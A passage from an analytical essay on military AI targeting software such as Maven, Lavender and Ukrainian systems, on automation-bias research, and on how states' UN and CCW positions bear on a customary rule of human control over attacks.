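The United States used software to rate people as possible terrorists before Lavender existed. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a National Security Agency program that analysed Pakistani phone records and scored people on how closely their movements and calls resembled those of terrorist couriers. The scores informed drone strikes, though they were probably only one part of the process.

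The Pentagon's main targeting software grew out of Project Maven, which it launched in 2017 to analyse drone video. People had previously analysed this video by eye, and by 2019 the Pentagon's drones in the Middle East had recorded more than four million hours of it. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

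The resulting program, Maven Smart System, covers more of the kill chain than the Israeli tools. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps. Image-recognition models detect a possible target in live satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around it, and analysts are responsible for validating the label. A user selects the target, and the program compares the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Maven also includes Anthropic's large language model, Claude, which lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

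In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. This comparison measures how many people did the work, not how often they misidentified a target, so it does not establish CSIS's conclusion that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour. Doing the same work with a hundredth of the staff also means that each person has to judge far more targets.

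Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the Maven software had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Moore said that people checked its recommendations and that it did not make the decisions to strike. Confirmation by a named official is good evidence that the military used the software in combat, but Moore's assurance is the only evidence of how well people checked the recommendations.

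The US military used Maven on a much larger scale in Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 alongside an Israeli campaign. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck without it. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, put the total at more than 5,500 targets on 11 March. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reported more than 13,000 by 6 April, two days before the ceasefire.

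Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the US credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. The official strike total averages about 340 a day over 38 days, so 1,000 a day fits the opening of the campaign much better than the rest. The total also does not distinguish targets proposed by software from those planners had identified before the war.

Cooper said that AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name the tools. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes The Washington Post's anonymous sources as saying that Maven and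 Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. None of these accounts gives the time a person spent on each target, so the calculation for Lavender cannot be repeated for American targeting.

On the first day of the campaign, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren. Klare cites a New York Times report, based on US officials, that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) write that it appears "increasingly certain" that Claude identified the school as a target. They cite an online essay and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that AI was blamed for a different and worse failure. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use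 of AI in warfare* (2026), written a month after the strike, found no confirmation either way, although the Washington Post had reported that the school was on a US target list. An old or mistaken entry on such a list could explain the strike without any AI, so the attack is weak evidence about Maven's accuracy.

Shoker and Dorsey report that the monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days. That figure does not show what part software played in any of the deaths. They also found that the Pentagon cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from about 40 to nine during 2025. The Pentagon says the centre built a layer of information about civilians for Maven. It says the centre also built an AI assistant that shortened the time needed to validate such information by 97 per cent in an exercise. Faster validation is not necessarily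 better, and nobody has independently verified the Pentagon's claims.

According to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded in 2026 that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of its AI model Claude and drop terms that restricted its use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute shows that the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model in such weapons, but not that it had done so.

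Other armed forces are adopting similar tools. NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025, and British forces tested a prototype targeting system called Project ASGARD at a NATO exercise in Estonia that year. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Britain presented ASGARD as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

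### Ukraine

Much of Ukraine's targeting software speeds up communication between the people who spot a target and the people who fire on it. Volunteers created Kropyva in 2014 to help artillery units plan and calculate their fire. A scout enters the coordinates of a Russian position on a tablet, and the program sends them to the nearest battery. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite reports that 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners use it. A similar system, GIS Arta, shares the locations of Russian forces in real time. Some experts describe such programs as traditional software, and in Kropyva's case a person finds the target. Counting every strike that passed through them as an AI strike would greatly overstate how often armed forces have used AI to choose targets.

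Ukraine also uses AI to find targets. Chatham House quotes the country's deputy defence minister as saying in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, identified targets and put them on a map. Another system, Griselda, processes information from satellites, drones, social networks and hacked Russian databases. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said in 2023 that information reached the user within 28 seconds. That figure does not show how long anyone considers the target.

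Commanders see much of this information on Delta, a digital map of the battlefield that the defence ministry built with NATO partners, and use it to decide where and how to attack. Küsters and Conradie report that Fedorov, by then defence minister, confirmed in March 2026 that battlefield data was training the targeting models within Delta. Palantir also supplies Ukraine, and its chief executive has claimed that its software is "responsible for most of the targeting" there, but this is weak evidence because the company sells the product. Ukrainian officials are better placed to know, but they too have an interest in advertising their technology, and they do not say in their statements how many AI detections an officer rejects.

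Other software runs on the drone itself, at the end of the kill chain. Pilots steer first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that carry explosives, by watching video from an onboard camera. Electronic jamming can cut the signal between pilot and drone before the drone reaches its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight, even if the signal fails.

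If a pilot has locked a drone on to a target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. It would become one if it lost its signal and then searched for a new vehicle to hit, but a video of the impact could look the same. Figures for uncrewed operations also do not measure how often weapons select their own targets. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has reported more than 22,000 robotic missions in three months, but people may have steered many of those machines.

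### Russia

Russia's best-known systems also operate late in the kill chain. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, describes Russia's use of short-range FPV drones, Lancet loitering munitions and long-range Shahed drones against Ukraine. Machine vision, which interprets camera images, helps with navigation and target recognition where jamming is heavy. The analysis concludes that a human commander still makes the final decision to engage, in keeping with Russia's claim in Geneva that people must remain responsible. It does not report how long that decision takes.

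The clearest case of continuous human control is an FPV drone that trails a fibre-optic cable. The cable resists jamming, so the operator can watch the target and abort the attack until the last moment. Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians, in what people have called a "human safari". These attacks show that close human control does not make an attack lawful when the person in control intends to kill civilians. Short-range drones of all kinds, with or without AI, killed 577 civilians in Ukraine in 2025 and injured 3,288, a 120 per cent rise in total casualties over the previous year.

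Far less information exists about Russian decision-support software. State media and manufacturers have promoted a command system called Acacia, which sends commanders battlefield data. The state corporation Rostec claims that one version can track up to 2,000 air targets at once, but Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish whether the army used it or was able to. Another system, Bylina, analyses enemy radar and radio signals and chooses how to jam them, reportedly sometimes without an operator. Reports since October 2023 indicate that Russia has used and lost some of these systems in Ukraine. Bylina is a poor precedent for a weapon that chooses whom to attack, because jamming a radar does not itself kill anyone.

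### Weapons that choose their own targets

Evidence that a person formally approves AI-assisted strikes is fairly strong. Israeli and American officials have said so, and even B., who described his own approval as a stamp, confirmed that he gave it. Evidence on how carefully people review the targets is weaker because it comes mostly from anonymous soldiers in one war.

The public evidence is weaker still for strikes by newer weapons that search for vehicles or people and hit them without human approval of the target. This uncertainty does not extend to mines or automatic missile defences. Human Rights Watch classes Ukraine's Saker Scout drone, Russia's Lancet, and Israel's Harpy and SkyStriker loitering munitions as autonomous. It adds that forces allied to one of Libya's rival governments "reportedly" used the Turkish-made Kargu-2.

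Such a list shows what weapons can do but does not prove that anyone used them that way in a particular attack. For example, Human Rights Watch classes the Lancet as autonomous, but according to the Lieber Institute's analysis, people make the final decision when Russia uses AI-assisted drones. Both can be right if the Lancet can select a target by itself but its operators usually select one for it. Debris would show the hardware but not necessarily the mode the operator launched it in, and only the army would have the mission records.

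American statements about Iran are similarly unclear. GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that US forces had "a lot of autonomous systems", including drones with AI features. It also reports that the campaign used LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone that flies into its target. Military officials use "autonomous" both for drones that select targets and for drones that only fly themselves to places people have chosen, and General Caine did not say which kind these were.

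### Do reviewers defer to the software?

A person who approves a target may add no judgment of their own to the program's recommendation. Researchers call the tendency to rely too much on automated advice "automation bias", and the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine "algorithm aversion". Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

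In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. Each cadet completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each. After each answer, the cadet usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could then change the answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct. They compared the results with those of 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

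In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages understate how often people accepted bad advice, because they also count trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the probability of following the advice when it was wrong was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

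The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. Those figures probably overstate distrust of the AI. The study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and its totals are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include many people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. The study also cautions that people may refuse to switch because they are confident in their own answer.

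The cadets' performance is a reason to doubt that human review is always empty. It is weaker evidence about review in Gaza, because the cadets worked under conditions that favoured independent judgement:

- They formed their own view before they saw the advice. B. saw a name only because Lavender had already proposed it.
- In the easier rounds, the picture contained everything they needed to check the answer. Lavender's reviewers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence.
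- The machine was wrong about half the time. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system is consistently accurate, so a program believed to be 90 per cent accurate may receive less scrutiny.
- No commander was demanding more targets. B. said that his superiors shouted at his unit to produce them.

The experiment had other limits. The cadets were volunteers and not experienced targeting officers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when people were more familiar with AI. The experiment also could not measure failures to act when a machine gives no warning.

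The cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This was sensible if the description was accurate. In Gaza, officers relied on an accuracy figure from one early sample, and the army later changed the threshold that determined who was on the list. Senior Israeli commanders could not adjust their trust this way because, according to the Post, their reports did not indicate whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source.

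People can also die when operators trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that reading.

Training may reduce automation bias, but it cannot correct an order to defer to the machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not the individual reviewer. Abraham's sources describe a procedure of that kind. They say the army told officers that they did not need to check Lavender's reasons, so automation bias alone would not explain the officers' reliance on it.

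## What do governments say the law requires?

Governments seldom give legal reasons for how their officers review targets identified by AI. When Admiral Cooper promised during the Iran campaign that humans would always make the final decision, he described US practice without claiming that the law required it. Governments address the law more directly in votes, negotiations and military manuals, but many of those statements are also only about policy.

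### Four years of votes

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and others in 2024 and 2025. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and also includes every member, votes on a draft in the autumn. The full Assembly then votes, usually in December.

| Year | First Committee: votes in favour | Full Assembly: for–against–abstaining | Who voted against in the full Assembly | US vote |
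|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 164–6–7 | Six states, including Israel, Russia and the United States | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | – | – | – |

The October 2026 figure comes from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, published by Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported the committee's 156 votes the year before. Attendance differs between the two stages, so committee votes are best compared with each other. Committee support slipped for two years and then recovered almost to its starting level.

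The United States voted for the first two resolutions under President Biden and against the third under President Trump. Israel abstained in 2023 and had also switched to voting against by 2025. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in January 2023, stayed in force throughout, so the change in the US vote looks like a change in diplomatic policy and is weak evidence that the US government had changed its view of the law.

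India's 2023 vote against the resolution is also weak evidence of its legal views. India has long wanted the subject to stay in the CCW, and its ambassador warned again in September 2026 against "parallel mandates" and a parallel set of rules. A state can vote against a resolution because it dislikes the forum, the timetable or the prospect of a treaty, without denying that people must control weapons.

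### What a resolution can prove

The International Court of Justice explained how to read such votes in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permitted a state to threaten or use them. Opponents pointed to a long series of Assembly resolutions, beginning in 1961, that declared their use illegal.

The Court held that resolutions, though not binding, can be evidence that states accept a rule as law or are coming to accept it. Whether a particular resolution is such evidence depends on "its content and the conditions of its adoption" and on whether states accept that it expresses a legal rule. A series of resolutions may show acceptance growing. The Court decided that the nuclear resolutions were a sign of deep concern but did not establish *opinio juris*, because several had drawn many negative votes and abstentions. The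 first had passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions.

The UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons have had much wider support than its resolutions on nuclear weapons. In 2025, about 93 per cent of the states that voted or abstained were in favour, compared with 54 per cent for the nuclear resolution in 1961. But while the nuclear resolutions declared a rule, those on autonomous weapons did not declare that the law already requires human control, so a vote in favour could not express that belief. In 2023 the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons, stressed an urgent need to address them, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, including on the role of humans in the use of force. In 2024 it arranged consultations in New York. In 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to "work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument",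 with a view to future negotiations.

The series of resolutions has moved towards negotiations. A resolution declaring that existing law requires a person to judge each attack would be far better evidence, if it passed by a similar margin. Even then, the Court's second criterion would be hard to meet, because Russia has voted against all three resolutions, the United States and Israel have joined it, and China abstained in 2023 and 2024. These states are among those with the most experience with the technology or the greatest capacity to build it.

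A separate resolution of December 2024 concerns military AI generally, so it covers targeting software as well as weapons. It affirms that international law applies throughout the life of such systems, a principle even Russia accepts, but it sets no standard for how carefully an officer must check a program's recommendation.

### From eleven principles to a consensus report

The texts negotiated in Geneva are more specific. In 2019 the GGE agreed eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's parties endorsed that November. The first is that IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons systems. The second, which is close to the responsibility rule, is that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. The states used weaker language on "human-machine interaction", which "should" ensure that weapons comply with the law and may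 take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles call for a responsible chain of human command and control, but they do not mention human control over a weapon or an attack.

In 2023 the parties gave the group a new task. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that the group was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a treaty or a document with no legal force. The group met formally for thirty days over three years, chaired by Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands. On the last evening the diplomats stopped the clock to keep negotiating, and they finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is dated 4 September.

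It contains the group's first agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which Aurel Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without any action by its operator, and the engagement must be lethal. The chair recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, it covers a munition that can choose its own targets even if operators usually choose them.

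This description normally excludes programs such as Lavender, which propose targets for a person to approve. But Sari points out that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, a program that normally advises officers might also be able to send targets to a weapon that needs no human approval. Read literally, the description could then cover the program too, though Sari thinks it unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

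The group also agreed that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law.

### What changed between July and September

The chair circulated a draft of the report in July 2026. In August and early September, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) described its provisions on human control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the report's adoption, records what delegations thought they had gained and lost. The UN makes these transcripts by speech recognition, and they are not official records, so single words may be wrong.

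| Subject | Draft of July 2026 | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Changes to a weapon's mission or targets | Only a human may make or authorise them | No such requirement |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required | Removed |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition weakened or omitted |
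| Ethical considerations | Mentioned | Removed |
| Law that users must obey | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |

Human Rights Watch described the last change as a narrowing to international humanitarian law alone. The chair, Brazil and Ireland referred to international law applicable in armed conflict, which is somewhat broader because it can include arms-control treaties.

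Some limits were dropped even earlier. In December 2025, the chair's working draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. That restriction had been removed by July, and the ICRC asked unsuccessfully for it to be restored.

Delegations argued at length about the change in word order. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final session, records their reasons. Israel objected to "human judgment and control" because it might suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously while it operates. Separating the words leaves room for people to exercise control through the weapon's design, its settings and the planning of the mission. Pakistan worried that separating them could lead a reader to conclude that a machine can supply the control, since only the judgment would be expressly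 human. Norway was also "very skeptical" of the new order, and said it had already made a major concession by accepting "human judgment and control".

As a compromise, the chair proposed saying that humans exercise control directly or indirectly. Italy later confirmed that the adopted report kept this idea. It makes the text acceptable to nearly everyone, including a government whose view is close to that of Crootof's State Z, which considers good programming enough.

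### Did the United States and Russia remove a duty to review targets?

The Washington Post reported in September that the US and Russian delegations had forced the removal of several safeguards, including one that would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises the report. The Post cited three people familiar with the talks and documents it had reviewed. These sources described nearly fifteen hours of revision behind closed doors on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave.

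Much of this is consistent with the public record. Human Rights Watch also blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for weakening widely supported provisions. Austria complained of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Cuba all listed predictability or reliability among the things lost.

The clause on reviewing targets is harder to confirm. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch both examined the human-control provisions of the July draft, and neither mentioned a duty to review each target that a machine selects. Two other provisions come close to imposing such a duty.

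The first was part of the chair's compromise during the final session. It allowed direct or indirect control, provided human beings "determine" that using the weapon will comply with IHL, based on the effects they expect the attack to have. Israel protested that this might require a human determination for each specific use, while Norway objected that a single determination before launch would satisfy it.

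The other candidate is the rule that only a human may change a weapon's mission or targets. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate was still explaining how her government understood a clause about mission parameters that a human had authorised. The following week, France and Norway named limits on changing those parameters among the report's omissions. The negotiators therefore seem to have removed this clause in the last hours, when, according to the Post, the Americans and Russians were rewriting the text.

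The Post's sources may have meant one of these provisions, or a clause found only in a closed-door draft. The two delegations probably removed some kind of human check. But there is no public sign that states had ever provisionally agreed to a review of every AI-selected target, so the episode is better evidence that the review rule lacks support than that it lost support.

### A legal duty, or a means of obeying one?

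Every party present, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom, accepted that human judgement and control are needed to comply with the law. This is the best evidence so far for a customary rule of human control. Its value as evidence depends on what "needed" means. If control is a legal requirement in its own right, an attack without it is unlawful even if it hits only soldiers. If control is just a way of obeying the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, an uncontrolled attack that satisfies those rules is lawful.

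Israel took the second view. Its delegate told the group that judgement and control "are not themselves a standalone rule of IHL" but possible means of supporting compliance. He wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome and let states decide how to reach it, and he said that IHL does not require a human determination for each use. These deliberate statements about the law, made in an official forum, weigh against a separate rule.

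Türkiye went further, to prevent anyone from citing the report against it. In a statement the United Nations recorded on 4 September, its delegate said that joining the consensus created no new obligations and that the word "must" in the report described only each state's existing obligations. Türkiye did not accept the formulations as "settled rules of customary international law", nor did it accept that references to control and human judgement set any standard beyond existing IHL. A government that makes such a record may be preparing to claim persistent objector status.

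States on the other side of the argument also limited their claims. Denmark supports a strong text, but its delegate acknowledged that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgement and control. Denmark still holds that using an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement, because nobody could otherwise comply with existing rules. The ICRC similarly said that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It regards this requirement as existing law.

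The British delegate gave the most detailed legal reasoning, based on the duties of precaution in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. On this view, a person must make the judgements that the article requires, and armed forces then put them into effect through "measures of control", which include managing the weapon and the place where it operates as well as human supervision. This reasoning supports the judgement rule, but not a rule that somebody must review each target.

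Norway argued that a decision before launch is not always enough, because the duty of constant care in Article 57 may require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. They must then be able to apply the new judgement to the weapon. Ireland had proposed similar wording, under which people would keep that ability throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can call off the attack.

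The disagreement extended to the practical measures, such as limits on where a weapon operates, for how long and against what types of target. Bangladesh wanted these to be clear obligations, and the ICRC described them as a minimum that already reflects military practice. Canada said they were not "existing or cumulative obligations", and Israel wanted to put "where appropriate" before them. Agreement on the list of measures is therefore poor evidence that states feel bound by them.

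The chair assumed that the choice of verb carried legal weight. The United Nations transcript of 3 September shows that he deleted one paragraph of the draft because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Portugal reminded delegations that they were "not codifying or developing new international law". France, which would like a negotiation, said that the text was not a treaty. The US delegate asked that anything presented as a legal principle be accurate, and that anything else be clearly marked as not being one. Because states negotiated the wording so carefully, it would be difficult to argue later that they had accepted a new rule unknowingly.

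### The positions of the military powers

The United States has a policy on human judgement and a separate view of the law. The policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It is an instruction to the department's own staff, and the government can rewrite it. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, which had not appeared by late September, according to IANS. If a new version dropped the phrase, the United States would have changed its policy without admitting any breach.

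The Pentagon sets out its legal view in the *Law of War Manual*, which states that the law of war does not specifically prohibit or restrict the use of autonomy in weapons. According to the manual, the rules on attacks bind people and do not require weapons to make legal determinations. As evidence of *opinio juris*, the manual supports a customary rule that people are responsible for the lawfulness of attacks, and counts against a customary ban on autonomous weapons.

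The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons fits that view, though it is weaker evidence of US legal opinion than the manual. A government that thought the law already prohibited such weapons would have given up little by accepting the limits. But the Pentagon may have objected mainly to a supplier setting conditions, and its demand for "any lawful use" of the model does not specify which uses are lawful.

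In Geneva the US delegation nevertheless praised the September report for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment" in complying with IHL. It also proposed that states exchange information about how they apply IHL to autonomous weapons. Such exchanges would help identify customary law by making some hidden state practice public.

Russia strongly endorses human control but refuses to define it. At the preparatory meeting its delegate said that existing law applies in full, that he saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. He called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" themselves. A state that defines its own duty could hardly ever breach it, so Russia's support helps establish the principle but does little to support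 any particular version of it.

China's position is similar, though its language is more supportive of human control. It wanted human control to be the core of the Geneva text and supported the original word order. It then objected to stating limits on scale, duration and area, and to wording that might imply constant control. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed treating weapons as unacceptable only if they are lethal, completely autonomous, indiscriminate in their effects, able to evolve by themselves, and impossible to stop. A military would have little reason to want a weapon with all five features, so the proposed ban would barely restrict China.

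India called the agreed elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation". It wants more deliberation before any negotiation and warns against stigmatising new technology. Ukraine, which uses AI in combat every day, was among the stronger supporters of a human role. Its delegate backed the requirement that a person determine in advance whether an attack will comply with IHL. He compared it to the "reasonable military commander" standard that an international criminal tribunal developed for judging attacks, and warned that some actors could exploit an undefined idea of control. Ukraine's position suggests that the armies with the most need for such weapons will not always resist legal limits.

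### An agreement that nobody wrote down

The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader and does not mention military decisions.

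Bessent's version is one side's oral summary. If both governments confirmed it, it would matter a good deal, because it would cover decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons. But nothing in it suggests that either president thought the law required human involvement, and "involved" would describe even an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds. An earlier understanding, also a political commitment, is better documented but narrower. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it.

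### The November mandate

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on legally binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them are parties to the CCW, about 55 per cent of its 128 parties. During the final session, Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the African parties, and both asked for negotiations based on the group's work. Austria, Mexico, Ireland and New Zealand said another round of discussion would not be enough.

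In the CCW, one objection can block a text even if a majority supports it. Singapore says it shares the aspiration for binding rules, but it doubted the value of a treaty that the states with significant capabilities did not join. The parties took their decision at a Review Conference in Geneva, which began in mid-November. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had urged delegates by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

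The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue for two more years. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russia's opposition weakened a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakening to the United States as well, and reports that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding.

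The parties now have a deadline and an agreed description of the weapons, so Deen's headline calling this a dead end is too pessimistic about the diplomacy. That progress changes little for customary law, because states that have expressly postponed the question of legal force have neither accepted nor denied that a rule binds them. Whatever their armed forces do and their officials say over the next two years will count as evidence.

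### Does asking for a treaty concede that no rule exists?

The campaign for a treaty can be used as evidence against a customary rule requiring human control. Governments do not usually demand a new law against something they believe is already illegal, so the 76 states that want negotiations on human control may think the law does not yet require it.

The 1996 opinion lends some support to this. The General Assembly had repeatedly asked for a convention prohibiting the use of nuclear weapons. The Court took these requests as a sign that many states wanted a specific prohibition, and it found that none had yet emerged in customary law. It also reasoned that the Assembly's 1961 resolution had applied general rules to nuclear weapons at some length, when it could simply have referred to a specific rule if one had existed.

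Supporters of a treaty have sometimes made the same concession. In its August paper, the ICRC asks for prohibitions "additional and complementary to existing IHL" and refers to strengthening the legal framework beyond that law. Human Rights Watch calls for negotiations on "a new law".

States often write treaties about rules they already accept. In 1946 the General Assembly affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law and, in the same resolution, started the process of drafting a convention. Two years later, states adopted the Genocide Convention, which confirmed the crime and added definitions and duties. A treaty can make a vague rule precise, provide for inspections or courts, and end arguments about what the rule means. Austria gave a similar reason in September, saying it wanted legal clarity because many national interpretations risked undermining existing law.

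Both arguments are too general. When a state calls for a treaty, its other statements show whether it thinks the treaty would create new law. In 1946 the Assembly affirmed the existing rule while asking for the convention, and a government that does the same for human control does not weaken its claim that the rule already exists. Brazil did something close to this at the preparatory meeting. It regretted that the September report did not recognise "obligations derived from existing IHL", in particular the prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, and in the same speech it asked for a binding protocol.

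The answer therefore depends on the rule. States that seek a treaty regularly describe human responsibility, and some human judgement about the lawfulness of an attack, as consequences of existing law, so their campaign does not weaken the case that those duties bind all states. But it does weaken the case for a customary ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC and others present that ban as an addition to existing law. A duty to review each target has the least support, since hardly any government has claimed that it exists and the Geneva draft did not clearly contain it.

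Israel and Russia oppose a treaty, arguing that existing law is sufficient, but both have accepted that complying with that law requires human control. This makes it hard for them to defend an attack over which nobody exercised any control by pointing out that no treaty forbids it. They can still argue about how little control is enough.

None of this settles how officers must treat the recommendations of targeting software. The proposed treaty would cover weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so a state that supports it takes no position on programs such as Lavender and Maven. Governments have said very little about what the law requires when armed forces use such programs, the most visible form of military AI so far, beyond the general point that the law applies.

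## Is battlefield use building the rule, blocking it or lowering the standard?

Because governments have said so little about the law on targeting software, most of the evidence comes from strikes and officials' explanations of them. A strike can strengthen a rule, stop one from forming or change how much it requires, and the official explanation often matters more than the strike. So far the evidence mainly suggests a low standard. American and Israeli officials say people make the final decisions, but neither government has accepted a legal duty to check each target to any particular depth.

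### Three effects of practice

Battlefield practice builds a rule of human control if armies keep people in charge of strikes and their governments accept that the law requires this. Under the ICJ's Nicaragua judgment, even a strike that breaks a recognised rule can confirm that rule if the government defends the strike by relying on an exception or justification within the rule itself.

States can block a rule if enough of them act against it, or follow it while insisting that they are not legally required to. Blocking a rule is easier than creating the opposite one. The International Law Commission (2018) cites the ICJ's opinion on nuclear weapons, which found that states had not accepted a rule as law because they were "profoundly divided".

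Practice lowers the standard if states agree on a rule's wording but come to accept very little as satisfying it. They may still say that a person must control each attack, or that attackers must take all feasible precautions, while expecting less control and treating fewer precautions as feasible. The same practice can also confirm the rule. An army that has an officer approve every strike supports the idea that a person must decide, even if its officers barely look at the targets.

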